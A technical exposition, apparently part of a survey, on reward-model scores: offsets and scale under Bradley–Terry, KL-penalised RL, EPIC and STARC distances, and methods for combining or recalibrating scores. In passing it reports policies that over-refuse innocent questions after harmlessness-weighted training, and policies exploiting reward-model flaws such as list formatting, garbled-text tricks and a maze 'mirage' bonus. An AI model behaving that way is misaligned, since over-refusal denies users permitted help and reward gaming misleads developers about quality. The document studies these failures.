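Take any reward model $r$ and add to its scores a quantity $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt $x$ but not on the response, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. For any two responses to the same prompt,

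$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = \big(r(x,y_1) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_2) + c(x)\big) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on this difference, so $r$ and $r'$ give the same probability to every human choice. Their loss is therefore the same on every preference pair, and collecting more comparisons cannot distinguish them. The offset can also differ for every prompt. B's scores are 3.5 below A's here and could be 8 above them on the next prompt without changing what either model predicts.

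Conversely, if two models predict the same probability for every pair of responses to a prompt, then $r' - r$ must be the same for every response. Enough comparisons for each prompt would leave only this offset undetermined. But preference datasets often have only one comparison per prompt, so much besides the offset depends on how the network generalizes from other prompts.

During training, the loss pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected response's score down equally hard, so it doesn't directly push their sum in either direction. If the network's last layer adds a constant to every score, the loss never changes that constant. The sum can still drift as the model learns the differences between scores, because the same parameters produce both scores. Reward models trained from different starting networks will generally end up with different offsets.

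*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, gives the same result. It concludes that developers should judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behavior it leads to, rather than treat a raw score as an absolute measure of value. The problem is specific to learning from comparisons. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a response is toxic, has no free offset.

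### Scale

In principle, the labels determine the scale, because two models that had both learned the true preference rates would have the same scale. In practice, the scale also depends on how noisy the labels are and how the developer trains on them. The same group of people could have labeled the data for both A and C, if A's developer trained on individual votes and C's on the majority verdicts of panels of five.

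If two models rank a pair of responses the same way, some change of offset and scale will always convert one model's scores into the other's, so it takes a third response to test whether the models differ only in offset and scale. If A gives the third response 1.0 and C's scores are always twice A's minus 1, C will also give it 1.0. If C gives it 4.0 instead, C ranks it above the second response while A ranks it below, and no change of offset or scale can remove that disagreement.

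### When offset and scale matter

Neither affects best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores for one prompt, so A, B and C would all keep the first response.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is less obvious. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from a well-known formula for the policy that maximizes the penalized objective:

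$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this policy is the best one, solve the formula for the score, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \ln\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \ln Z(x)$. Substituting this into the objective for a single prompt gives

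$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the objective is highest there.

Adding an offset $c(x)$ to the scores multiplies both the numerator of $\pi^*$ and $Z(x)$ by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, so the offset cancels. The scale of the scores does affect $\pi^*$. Scores enter the formula only as $r/\beta$, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

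Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the starting policy is equally likely to write either of the two responses in the example. Under the best policy for A or B, the first response is $e^{1.1} \approx 3$ times as likely as the second. Under the best policy for C, it is $e^{2.2} \approx 9$ times as likely, the same ratio that A would give with $\beta = 0.5$. A developer who replaces A with C and leaves $\beta$ unchanged in effect halves the penalty.

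This result describes the end point of training, which real training may not reach. During training, the algorithm estimates each update from a sample of responses, and a large offset makes these estimates noisier. Many algorithms avoid this by subtracting an estimate of the average score for each prompt.

Other uses of the scores are more sensitive:

| Use of the scores | Effect of an offset that varies by prompt | Effect of multiplying all scores by a constant |
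|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | None | None |
| Predicting how often people prefer one response | None | Changes the prediction |
| Best policy under a KL penalty | None | Same as dividing $\beta$ by the constant |
| Keeping responses above a fixed score | Changes which ones pass | Changes which ones pass, unless the cut-off is zero |
| Ranking responses to different prompts | Changes the ranking | None |
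| Choosing by the average of several models | None | Changes how much each model counts |
| Choosing by the minimum or median of several models | Changes the choice | Changes the choice |

If a developer keeps only responses that score above zero, both responses pass under models A and C but fail under model B, even though A and B make identical predictions about people's choices.

Comparing scores between prompts is risky even with a single model. If A gives 3.1 to a recipe and 2.0 to an answer about tax, that doesn't mean the recipe is better, because the training loss doesn't compare responses to different prompts. A network that uses the same parameters for every prompt may well learn sensible offsets between prompts, as the Llama 2 reward models seem to have done, but the loss doesn't guarantee this, so a developer would have to check.

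Transforming the scores can make the offset matter again in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues use the function $\ln\sigma(\cdot)$, which flattens out at high values, to reduce the reward for improving responses that are already good. Applied directly to A's scores, it gives −0.04 and −0.13, a gap of 0.08. Applied to B's, it gives −0.91 and −1.70, a gap of 0.79. Although the two models made the same prediction, B now rewards the improvement more than nine times as much. To avoid this, they first subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt.

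The offset also undermines some ways of combining models. A cautious developer might score each response by the lowest score that any of several models gives it, so that one low score is enough to hold the response back. In the example, B gives both responses their lowest score, so the minimum is always B's score and the median is always A's. On another prompt, the offsets might make C's scores the lowest, and the developer would then be following C for reasons unrelated to the quality of the responses. Eisenstein and colleagues call the minimum and median "meaningless" under these conditions, and they trained their own models with an extra penalty that discourages arbitrary offsets. Averaging avoids the problem because the combined offset still depends only on the prompt, but C then counts twice as much as A or B.

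The same issue arises when the models measure different qualities. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) train a policy to follow instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" by rewarding it with a weighted sum of two reward models' scores. The effect of these percentages depends on the two models' scales. If the harmlessness scores were twice as spread out as the helpfulness scores, weighting each at 50% would act like a two-to-one weighting in favor of harmlessness.

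### Different people and different criteria

Some reward models disagree because they were built to judge different qualities. Lee and colleagues scored responses from a language model that had not yet been trained for harmlessness or helpfulness, using a separate reward model for each quality. The same developer trained both reward models on different parts of Anthropic's public comparison data. On Anthropic's prompts, the two models ordered only 26% of response pairs the same way, while two unrelated rankings would agree on about 50%. On summaries, a model for overall quality and a model for faithfulness to the source agreed on 44% of pairs.

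Putting the harmlessness and helpfulness scores on a common scale would not resolve this disagreement, because shifting and stretching the scores does not change how each set ranks the responses. Someone still has to decide how much of one quality to give up for the other.

Reward models with the same purpose can disagree because different people labeled their training data. In the earlier example, one group prefers a response to the alternative 90% of the time and the other group prefers it 30% of the time. A model trained on either group alone could be perfectly calibrated for that group, yet the two models would rank the responses in opposite orders. Neither model would be wrong about its own group, and averaging their scores means deciding how much each group should count.

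### Unfamiliar responses

Reward models can also disagree when they have the same purpose, training data and accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues showed this in 2023. They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in the random seed, a number that set the starting weights and the sample of text each model learned from. They then trained five reward models from each one, again changing only the seed, which gave them 25 reward models for each task. They repeated this at three model sizes.

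The reward models learned from human comparisons for two of the tasks, summarizing online posts and answering helpfully. The next table gives their average accuracy on held-out pairs, with the standard deviation across the 25 models. The last two columns show how often two reward models scored the same response highest in best-of-16.

| Task and size (parameters) | Accuracy | Same pick, same pretraining run | Same pick, different pretraining runs |
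|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3% | 70% | 45% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7% | 65% | 39% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8% | 57% | 40% |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 66.7 ± 0.7% | 62% | 41% |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 68.5 ± 0.4% | 58% | 41% |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 69.2 ± 0.6% | 55% | 44% |

Within each row, the 25 models had almost the same held-out accuracy, but models from different pretraining runs picked different responses more than half the time. Differences in offset or scale can't explain this, because best-of-16 depends only on the order of the scores. Larger models didn't agree more, and among models from the same pretraining run, agreement fell with size.

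The disagreement is somewhat smaller than these figures make it look. Any 16 responses are likely to include several good ones with similar scores, so a small difference in scoring is enough to change which comes first. Models from different runs agreed about 80% of the time when choosing between two responses, and 26 to 30% of the time when choosing among 64 summaries. Random picks from 16 responses would match about 6% of the time, so the models still had a lot in common.

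Reward models from different pretraining runs also gave high scores to each other's top picks. When one of the largest summary models picked the best of 64 responses, it gave its picks an average score of 2.88, up from 0.67 for a typical response. Models from other pretraining runs gave the same picks an average of 2.35, an increase about three quarters as large, so the models differed mostly on which of the good responses was best. As reinforcement learning changed the summaries, the models' rankings of them grew less alike, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models came from different pretraining runs.

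Most reward models differ by more than a random seed, because they start from language models that different companies trained on different text. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared ten leading open reward models, most of them near the top of the same benchmark. Each model scored every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models' rankings of these answers differed markedly, even between models from the same developer, and the team concluded that people should not treat reward models as interchangeable.

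A follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), traced part of the difference to the language models that the reward models were built on. It used 54 versions of the question and compared the ranks of words rather than their raw scores, which removes any difference in offset or scale. Reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher than those built on Google's Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about love and relationships higher. The effect was medium-sized. The language models had the same leanings before they were trained as reward models.

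To test whether preference data would remove the difference, the team trained one reward model on Llama and another on Gemma with identical settings and the same 77,000 comparisons. The gap narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. With a different dataset, about 100,000 comparisons largely closed it, but a model built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after the same amount of data. These results come from one-word answers, which are unlike the responses in most preference datasets, so they may overstate the differences on ordinary requests. They suggest that where the comparisons provide little information, a reward model's scores depend more on what the model learned before preference training.

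Lee and colleagues also found that two reward models for harmlessness appeared to disagree about refusals. They trained policies on Anthropic's prompts using one model, then rescored the responses with the other, which had not been used in training. When told to put most of the weight on harmlessness, the policies refused even innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The model used in training gave these refusals positive scores, and the other gave them negative scores.

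Opposite signs alone don't show that two models disagree, because A and B also give each response scores of opposite sign and yet predict exactly the same preferences. A better test is whether each model scores the refusal above or below a helpful answer to the same question. Lee and colleagues don't report that comparison, but they did find that the policies' harmlessness scores from the second model, averaged over a set of test prompts, fell as the instructions put more weight on harmlessness. An offset would shift all of these averages by the same amount, so it could not cause the decline. The two models therefore do seem to disagree about needless refusals.

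The training model's error plausibly comes from Anthropic's harmlessness data. People were trying to provoke bad behavior, so a refusal was often the better response. A model could learn from this that refusals are good in general, with little loss of accuracy on similar pairs. The problem did not appear on a second dataset, whose prompts really are harmful.

### Measuring how far apart two reward models are

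Researchers have developed distance measures that ignore offset and scale, so they measure only real disagreement. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced one called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It was designed for tasks with many steps, such as steering a robot, where the reward $R(s,a,s')$ depends on the current state $s$, the action $a$ and the next state $s'$. In these tasks, adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward at each step doesn't change which policy is best, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state and $\gamma$ is the discount applied to later rewards. The best policy stays the same because the amount added for arriving in a state is cancelled, after discounting, by the amount subtracted for leaving it at the next step.

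A reward model that scores whole responses is a simple special case. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and nothing comes afterwards, so $\gamma$ can be set to zero. The added term becomes $-\Phi(x)$, a function of the prompt alone, which is the offset again. EPIC's first step then reduces to subtracting the average score of the responses to each prompt:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[r(x,y')\big]$$

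The second step takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two models' adjusted scores, which doesn't depend on their scales, and turns it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 when the adjusted scores are proportional, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated, and 1 when they are exactly opposed. Suppose A scores three responses 3.1, 2.0 and 1.0. If C scores them 5.2, 3.0 and 1.0, the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. If C gives the third response 4.0 instead, the correlation drops to 0.57 and the distance is 0.46.

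An EPIC distance of zero means that the two models have the same best policy when there is no KL penalty. With a penalty, their best policies may differ because the scale of the rewards then matters. For example, A and C are at distance zero on the original pair but lead to different policies at the same $\beta$. EPIC ignores scale, so it also can't detect that one of two models is over-confident.

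The distance also depends heavily on which responses go into it. Gleave and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward, by one model's measure, a developer can lose by training on the other model instead. For single responses the limit is

$$16\,K\,\lVert r \rVert\, D$$

where $\lVert r \rVert$ is the typical size of the first model's scores. $K$ is at least as large as the greatest factor by which either model's best policy favors a response compared with the sample used to compute $D$. If training makes some response 1,000 times as common as it was in the sample, then even a distance of 0.01 only limits the loss to 160 times the size of a typical score, which is no protection at all.

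To demonstrate the danger, they took the true reward in a simulated maze and added a large bonus around one out-of-the-way spot, which they called a mirage. Measured on a sample of random movements, the EPIC distance between this reward and the true one was 0.017. A reward learned from preferences was four times as far away, at 0.069. Yet a policy trained on the learned reward got a return of −5.6, close to the −5.2 from training on the true reward, while a policy trained on the mirage got −30.4. Random movement seldom reached the spot, so the bonus had little effect on the distance. When they added an expert's movements, the sample covered more of the maze and the mirage's distance rose to 0.397. A reward model that badly overrates some rare kind of response could escape notice in the same way.

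*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a family of distances with stronger guarantees. A STARC distance also removes the offset and scale before comparing two reward functions, and it ignores differences that depend on which next state follows an action, as long as the action's average reward is the same. Ignoring these differences requires knowing how the environment responds to actions, or at least being able to sample from it. For a model that scores whole responses, this extra step changes little, since nothing follows the response.

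A STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. The distance also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. A small distance guarantees a small loss, and a large distance means that some change of policy would look like an improvement under one reward but cause a large loss under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC offers no such guarantee. They also compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, where the actual loss is easy to compute. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the corresponding version of STARC.

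The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, and the guarantees apply to the exact distance. In larger problems, researchers have to estimate the distance from samples, and the estimates can be very inaccurate. In a simulated robot arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two rewards whose true distance was zero, and a distance of 1.7 between two exactly opposite rewards. The method still put the rewards they tested in the right order, so it may be more useful for ranking rewards by distance than for measuring the distances themselves. Distances between reward models would also have to be estimated from samples, because nobody can list every response a language model might write, and those samples could miss the responses that matter.

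The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends these distances for datasets that contain the true rewards. Human comparisons don't contain true rewards, so the distance between two reward models shows how much they disagree but not which is closer to people's preferences. Gleave and colleagues suggest looking for clusters of models that agree, because several methods are more likely to reach the same answer if it is right. This works best when the models are independent. In the experiment with 25 reward models, those from the same pretraining run would have formed clusters, although they were no more accurate than the rest.

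## How can scores from different reward models be put on one scale or combined?

A developer who has several reward models still has to turn their scores into one decision. Suppose one model scores helpfulness, another scores safety, and the developer must choose between two responses to the same prompt. Response 1 scores 4 on helpfulness and −1 on safety, while response 2 scores 1 on helpfulness and 0.5 on safety. Adding the scores gives 3 for response 1 and 1.5 for response 2, so the developer would choose response 1.

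Now suppose typical responses average zero under both models, with a standard deviation of 3 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety. Candidate 1's safety score is then two standard deviations below average, while its helpfulness score is only 1.33 above. Dividing each score by its standard deviation before adding gives −0.67 for candidate 1 and 1.33 for candidate 2, so candidate 2 ranks higher.

The standardized sum is also a choice of weights, though it may look more objective. Dividing by 3 and 0.5 makes one point of safety count as much as six points of helpfulness, whereas the raw sum counts a point of each equally. Candidate 2 is better if a point of safety is worth more than two points of helpfulness, and no statistic computed from the scores can determine whether it is.

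### Shifting and rescaling

Subtracting the average score that each reward model gives a reference policy's responses gives the models a common zero point. Gao and colleagues did this to compare reward models of different sizes, using the starting policy as the reference. A score of 2 then means two points above the starting policy's average. Scores centered on two different policies still aren't comparable, because the zero depends on the policy.

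Centering with a single average also works only if the offset is the same for every prompt, which the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't guarantee. If a model's scores are two points too high on half of the prompts and two points too low on the other half, the errors cancel in the average, so centering doesn't remove them. Subtracting a separate average for each prompt does, but it requires several responses per prompt. Wang and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each prompt in a training set, then trained models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the scores for new prompts. Centering by prompt also hides real differences in quality between prompts, because a policy that is good at recipes and bad at tax questions will average zero on both.

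Dividing each reward model's scores by their standard deviation treats a typical difference in score as equally important under every model. This can be a serious mistake when responses hardly vary in the quality being scored. If nearly all of a policy's responses are equally safe, their safety scores differ mainly by noise, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies it.

Standardizing can also distort scores that were already comparable. Suppose both models in the example are calibrated. The helpfulness gap of 3 then means 95% of judges would find candidate 1 more helpful, and the safety gap of 1.5 means 82% would find candidate 2 safer. After standardizing, the gaps are 1 and 3, which would correspond to 73% and 95%.

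A developer can keep scores tied to people's choices by fitting a temperature to each reward model on the same held-out comparisons, so that one point means one unit of log-odds for every model. Gao and colleagues did this with labels that recorded their gold model's confidence. Suppose two models always score one response in a pair two points above the other, and the first model picks the response people prefer 80% of the time and the second 60%. Fitting the temperatures changes their gaps to 1.39 and 0.41, so the more accurate model counts over three times as much when they disagree, whereas standardizing would give them equal influence.

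Refitting works best for models that are meant to predict the same preference. A helpfulness model and a safety model need separate labels, and combining their scores still requires choosing weights. Refitting also doesn't remove the offset, can't correct a wrong ranking, and may not hold for responses unlike the held-out ones.

### Fixing the zero during training

Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with the offset earlier, by adding a penalty to the training loss:

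$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} = \mathcal{L} + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y_c) + r(x,y_r))^2\big]$$

Here $\eta$ is a small positive number. Suppose a model scores two responses 3.1 and 2.0. Lowering both scores by 2.55 gives 0.55 and −0.55, which leaves their difference and the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged but reduces the penalty to zero. Two models that predict the same preference probability for this pair should therefore give the same two scores.

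The penalty pulls the midpoint of every pair toward zero, even when both responses are excellent or both are terrible. It also changes the score differences slightly. Suppose three responses to a prompt should score 1, 0 and −1. The top two add up to 1 and the bottom two to −1, so adding the same constant to all three scores can't bring both sums to zero. The penalty pushes the scores closer together instead, which is a reason to keep $\eta$ small. The method doesn't put different models on a common scale, and a developer who downloads a finished reward model can't use it. On prompts unlike the training data, the offset depends on how the network generalizes.

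### Ranks and win rates

Ranking the responses to each prompt discards the offset, the scale and any stretching that preserves the order, but it also gives every step in the ranking the same value. In the example, the candidates tie because each comes first on one quality and second on the other, and they would still tie if candidate 1's safety score were −10.

A win rate against a reference response keeps more information. The developer scores a fixed reference response to the same prompt and computes $\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}))$, the predicted share of people who would prefer the new response. Any offset for that prompt cancels because it is added to both scores. The scale doesn't cancel, so an over-confident model gives win rates too close to 0% or 100%. If the reference scores zero on both qualities, candidate 1 has win rates of 98% and 27%, and candidate 2 has 73% and 62%,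 so candidate 2 has the higher average, 68% against 63%.

If the reference is very poor, nearly every response beats it almost all of the time, so win rates barely distinguish good responses from excellent ones.

### Llama 2's switch

Meta avoided adding the two scores altogether. Touvron and colleagues explain that helpfulness and safety can pull against each other, which makes it hard for one reward model to judge both, so Meta trained a model for each. During reinforcement learning, a rule chose which of the two scores to use:

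$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky, or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$R_s$ and $R_h$ are the safety and helpfulness scores, converted by the logistic function to numbers between 0 and 1. Meta used $R_s$ for prompts it had tagged because they might elicit unsafe responses, and for any response whose $R_s$ was below 0.15. It used $R_h$ for the rest. Meta then converted the chosen score back to log-odds and "whitened" it, which normally means shifting and scaling the scores to mean zero and standard deviation one. Touvron and colleagues say that this made training more stable and balanced the reward against the KL penalty.

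On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses the threshold flagged were unsafe (its precision), but it caught only 55% of the unsafe responses (its recall). On an untagged prompt, an unsafe response that the threshold missed would be rewarded for its helpfulness alone. The threshold is also specific to one safety model. Adding 1 to that model's log-odds would raise a score from 0.15 to 0.32, well above the threshold, so Meta would need to choose a new threshold whenever it retrained the model.

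The switch still compares the two models' scores, though less visibly, because the rewards on either side of the threshold come from different scales. Suppose an untagged prompt gets three responses. The first is helpful but unsafe, and its reward is its safety score of 0.14. The second is safe but useless, and its reward is its helpfulness score of 0.05, so the unsafe response gets the higher reward. The third has a safety score of 0.16 and a helpfulness score of 0.90, and its reward is 0.90 although it is hardly safer than the first. A switch is nonetheless a reasonable way to give safety priority.

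### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang and colleagues instead ask what reward would produce the policy a developer wants. Suppose the goal is a policy that writes what the starting policy $\pi_0$ would write, given that the response is good. By Bayes' rule, that policy's probabilities are proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,p(\text{good} \mid x,y)$. Raising the second factor to the power $1/\beta$ lets the developer control how strongly training favors good responses:

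$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\; p(\text{good} \mid x,y)^{1/\beta}$$

The best policy for a reward $u$ under a KL penalty is proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{u(x,y)/\beta}$. The two expressions match if $u = \ln p(\text{good} \mid x,y)$. It remains to define "good", and Wang and colleagues count a response as good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference response. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of that, so

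$$u(x,y) = \ln \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The transformation greatly reduces the reward for improving a response that is already good. Suppose that 99% of people prefer one response to the reference and 99.9% prefer another. Their scores differ by 2.3 in log-odds. With $\beta = 1$, training on the raw scores multiplies the starting policy's ratio of the second response's probability to the first's by about 10. The transformed rewards differ by only $\ln 0.999 - \ln 0.99 \approx 0.009$, so training on them multiplies that ratio by only 1.01. The two preference rates differ by nine people in a thousand, which a reward model probably can't detect reliably.

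If $p$ is a response's win rate against the reference, a small increase in its score raises the transformed reward by $1-p$ times that increase. This multiplier is 0.95 for a response that wins 5% of the time and 0.01 for one that wins 99% of the time.

The transformed rewards for different qualities can also be added together. Adding log-probabilities multiplies the probabilities, so the sum is the logarithm of the probability that a response is good in every respect, assuming that the judgments of each quality are independent for a given response. Wang and colleagues compare a response with win rates of 90% on two qualities to one with 45% and 99%. The raw log-odds add up to 4.39 for both responses, but the probability of being good on both qualities is 81% for the first and 45% for the second. With $\beta = 1$, training therefore favors the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

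Here are the results of each rule for the original two candidates, with reference responses that score zero on both qualities:

| Rule | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1 |
| Standardized sum | −0.67 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Sum of ranks (lower is better) | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| Average win rate | 63% | 68% | 2 |
| Llama 2's switch, untagged prompt | 0.98 | 0.73 | 1 |
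| Llama 2's switch, prompt tagged as risky | 0.27 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Log-sigmoid sum | −1.33 | −0.79 | 2 |

The log-sigmoid method still involves weighting, because the choice of reference responses affects how much each quality counts, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. If the helpfulness reference scored 3 instead of 0, the log-sigmoid sums would be −1.63 and −2.60, and candidate 1 would win. A lower-scoring reference for one quality makes that quality's reward level off sooner, so training concentrates on the other.

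They tested the method with small reward models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. For harmlessness, the reference score was that of a stock refusal. For helpfulness, it was the estimated 85th percentile of scores for the starting policy's responses to the prompt. At every level of KL divergence they tried, policies trained on the transformed reward beat those trained on the raw one. The policies trained on the transformed reward were also less likely to write answers as lists or tell people to consult a professional, two habits that the reward models scored too highly.

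Neither step of the method improved the results on its own. Subtracting the reference score left them unchanged, as expected in theory, because the offset doesn't affect which policy is best. Applying the log-sigmoid function without a reference score made the results worse.

When helpfulness and harmlessness scores were combined, the transformed sum beat the best of nine weighted sums of raw scores, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n with up to 191 responses. The advantage appeared even when policies had changed too little to exploit the reward models much, so it probably came from favoring balanced responses. However, the test suited the transformed sum, because a response counted as a success only if it beat the starting policy's median on both qualities, which is close to what that sum rewards. The judges were also AI models, including a larger reward model trained on the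 same comparisons, so the experiments don't show how much people would notice the difference.

### Normalizing each reward within a group

Many developers now train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that response. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them before normalizing.

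Normalizing the total removes its offset and scale but not the differences in scale between its parts. If helpfulness and safety scores within a group have standard deviations of 3 and 0.5 and are unrelated, helpfulness accounts for 97% of the variance of their sum. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose normalizing each reward separately before adding. For reward $k$ and response $j$ in a group,

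$$A_k^{(j)} = \frac{r_k^{(j)} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}, \qquad A^{(j)} = \sum_k w_k\, A_k^{(j)}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight on each reward. A final normalization over the whole batch of prompts keeps the advantages from growing as developers add more rewards.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two groups of two responses, whose rewards come from two pass-or-fail tests. The first response fails both tests in each group. The second response passes one test in the first group and both in the second. GRPO gives the responses advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both groups, although passing two tests is better than passing one. GDPO gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first group and −1.41 and 1.41 in the second.

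But the same formula can discard the size of the differences between scores. In a group of two responses, a normalized reward shows only which one scored higher. The two candidates from the start of this section would each get 0.71 on one quality and −0.71 on the other, so both would have an advantage of zero. Safety scores of 0.50 and 0.51 would have as much influence as scores of −1 and 0.5. Larger groups reduce this problem, but a reward that barely varies within a group still gets the same spread as one that varies a lot.

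Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming, and GDPO did better on all three. On AIME, a mathematics competition, it raised accuracy by up to 6.3% for one small model and 2.3% for another, while keeping more of the responses short. In the mathematics task, the correctness reward under GRPO began to fall after about 400 training steps, and GDPO avoided this. Most of these rewards were rules that check an answer's correctness, length or format, so the results are only indirect evidence about combining reward models trained on human preferences.

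They also found that, even after normalization, if one goal is much easier than another, the policy may optimize the easier one regardless of its weight. To address this, they give the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold, for example rewarding brevity only in correct answers. Like Llama 2's switch, this prioritizes one goal instead of trading it off against the other.

In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) combined PickScore, a reward model trained on about 500,000 human comparisons of images, with a checklist that measures how much of the prompt an image follows. The table shows how each score changed after they trained the image model FLUX.1-dev.

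| Trained to raise | Change in checklist score | Change in PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore only | −1.1% | Not given |
| Checklist score only | +6.8% | −2.5% |
| Both, with GDPO | +10.5% | +3.5% |

Training on both rewards raised both scores, and raised the checklist score more than training on the checklist alone. This shows that using two rewards helped, but doesn't isolate the effect of normalization. Ban and colleagues separately report that GDPO combined the two rewards more effectively than GRPO.

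*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a larger project from the same group, combined two checklist scores with a preference score from a model trained on about five million votes. The team standardized the three scores over each batch and weighted them equally, but applied one checklist only to prompts that called for a strict reading. They also built detectors for known tricks, such as adding garbled text. When a detector fired, it cancelled any positive preference score, but a response received no bonus for avoiding the trick. In blind public votes, the resulting version of FLUX.2-dev scored 69 Elo points higher than the original, equivalent to winning about 60% of comparisons.

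That gain came from the whole recipe, which also averaged the weights of several trained policies. The offset can keep the cancellation rule from working. The preference score counts as positive only if it is above the batch average, so if the model scores every response to a prompt below that average, the detectors have no positive score to cancel.

### Correcting scores for who wrote the response, and for length

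A reward model may also give systematically higher scores to responses from particular language models. In *CHARM* (unrelated to the similarly named method for role-play), Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025) found this by comparing the average reward model scores of different language models' responses with the language models' Chatbot Arena ratings. Scores generally rose with ratings, but some small language models scored higher than models with much higher ratings. The overrated models had all been trained on preferences, and the most overrated was a version of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

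CHARM estimates the size of this error from win rates. The Arena ratings of two language models imply how often people should prefer one to the other, and the reward model's scores for their responses imply another figure. CHARM finds the one offset $\Delta$ that makes the two agree on average:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^{O}) + \Delta - r(x_i,y_i^{R})\big) \approx \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_R-E_O)/400}}$$

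Here $y_i^O$ and $y_i^R$ are the responses of the overrated model and a reference model to prompt $x_i$, and $E_O$ and $E_R$ are their ratings. If the ratings imply that the overrated model wins 40% of the time, but the reward model gives it a 70% chance on every pair, the offset is −1.25. A developer usually won't know which model wrote a response, so CHARM uses the adjusted scores to relabel 20,000 pairs and trains the reward model further on those labels, instead of applying the offset directly.

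Zhu and colleagues tried this on five reward models, using GPT-4o mini as the reference. The most biased model improved from 69.9% to 71.5% on RM-Bench, a benchmark in which the better response often differs only subtly from the worse one. The same extra training with unadjusted labels gave 70.0%, so the adjustment accounted for nearly all of the gain. The least biased model fell slightly, from 66.3% to 66.0%. Across the pairs of language models they tried, larger mismatches with the Arena ratings generally came with larger improvements.

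A single offset assumes that all of the overrated model's responses are equally overrated. Zhu and colleagues found that estimating a separate offset for each of six kinds of prompt raised the benchmark result by another 0.9 points. The method also assumes that Arena ratings are the right target for the prompts in use, but Arena's visitors may reward style too. Emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in winning as in losing responses before the correction, and 0.6 times as often afterwards. This may be an overcorrection, but nobody measured how much people like emojis in these responses.

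In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) correct scores without further training or human labels. They treat each score as the sum of the response's quality and a bonus for its length. They estimate the bonus by fitting a smooth curve to the average score at each length, then subtract it. Suppose 300-word answers average 2.0 and 100-word answers average 1.2. A 300-word answer that scores 2.3 is 0.3 above the average for its length, while a 100-word answer that scores 1.8 is 0.6 above, so the shorter answer now ranks higher.

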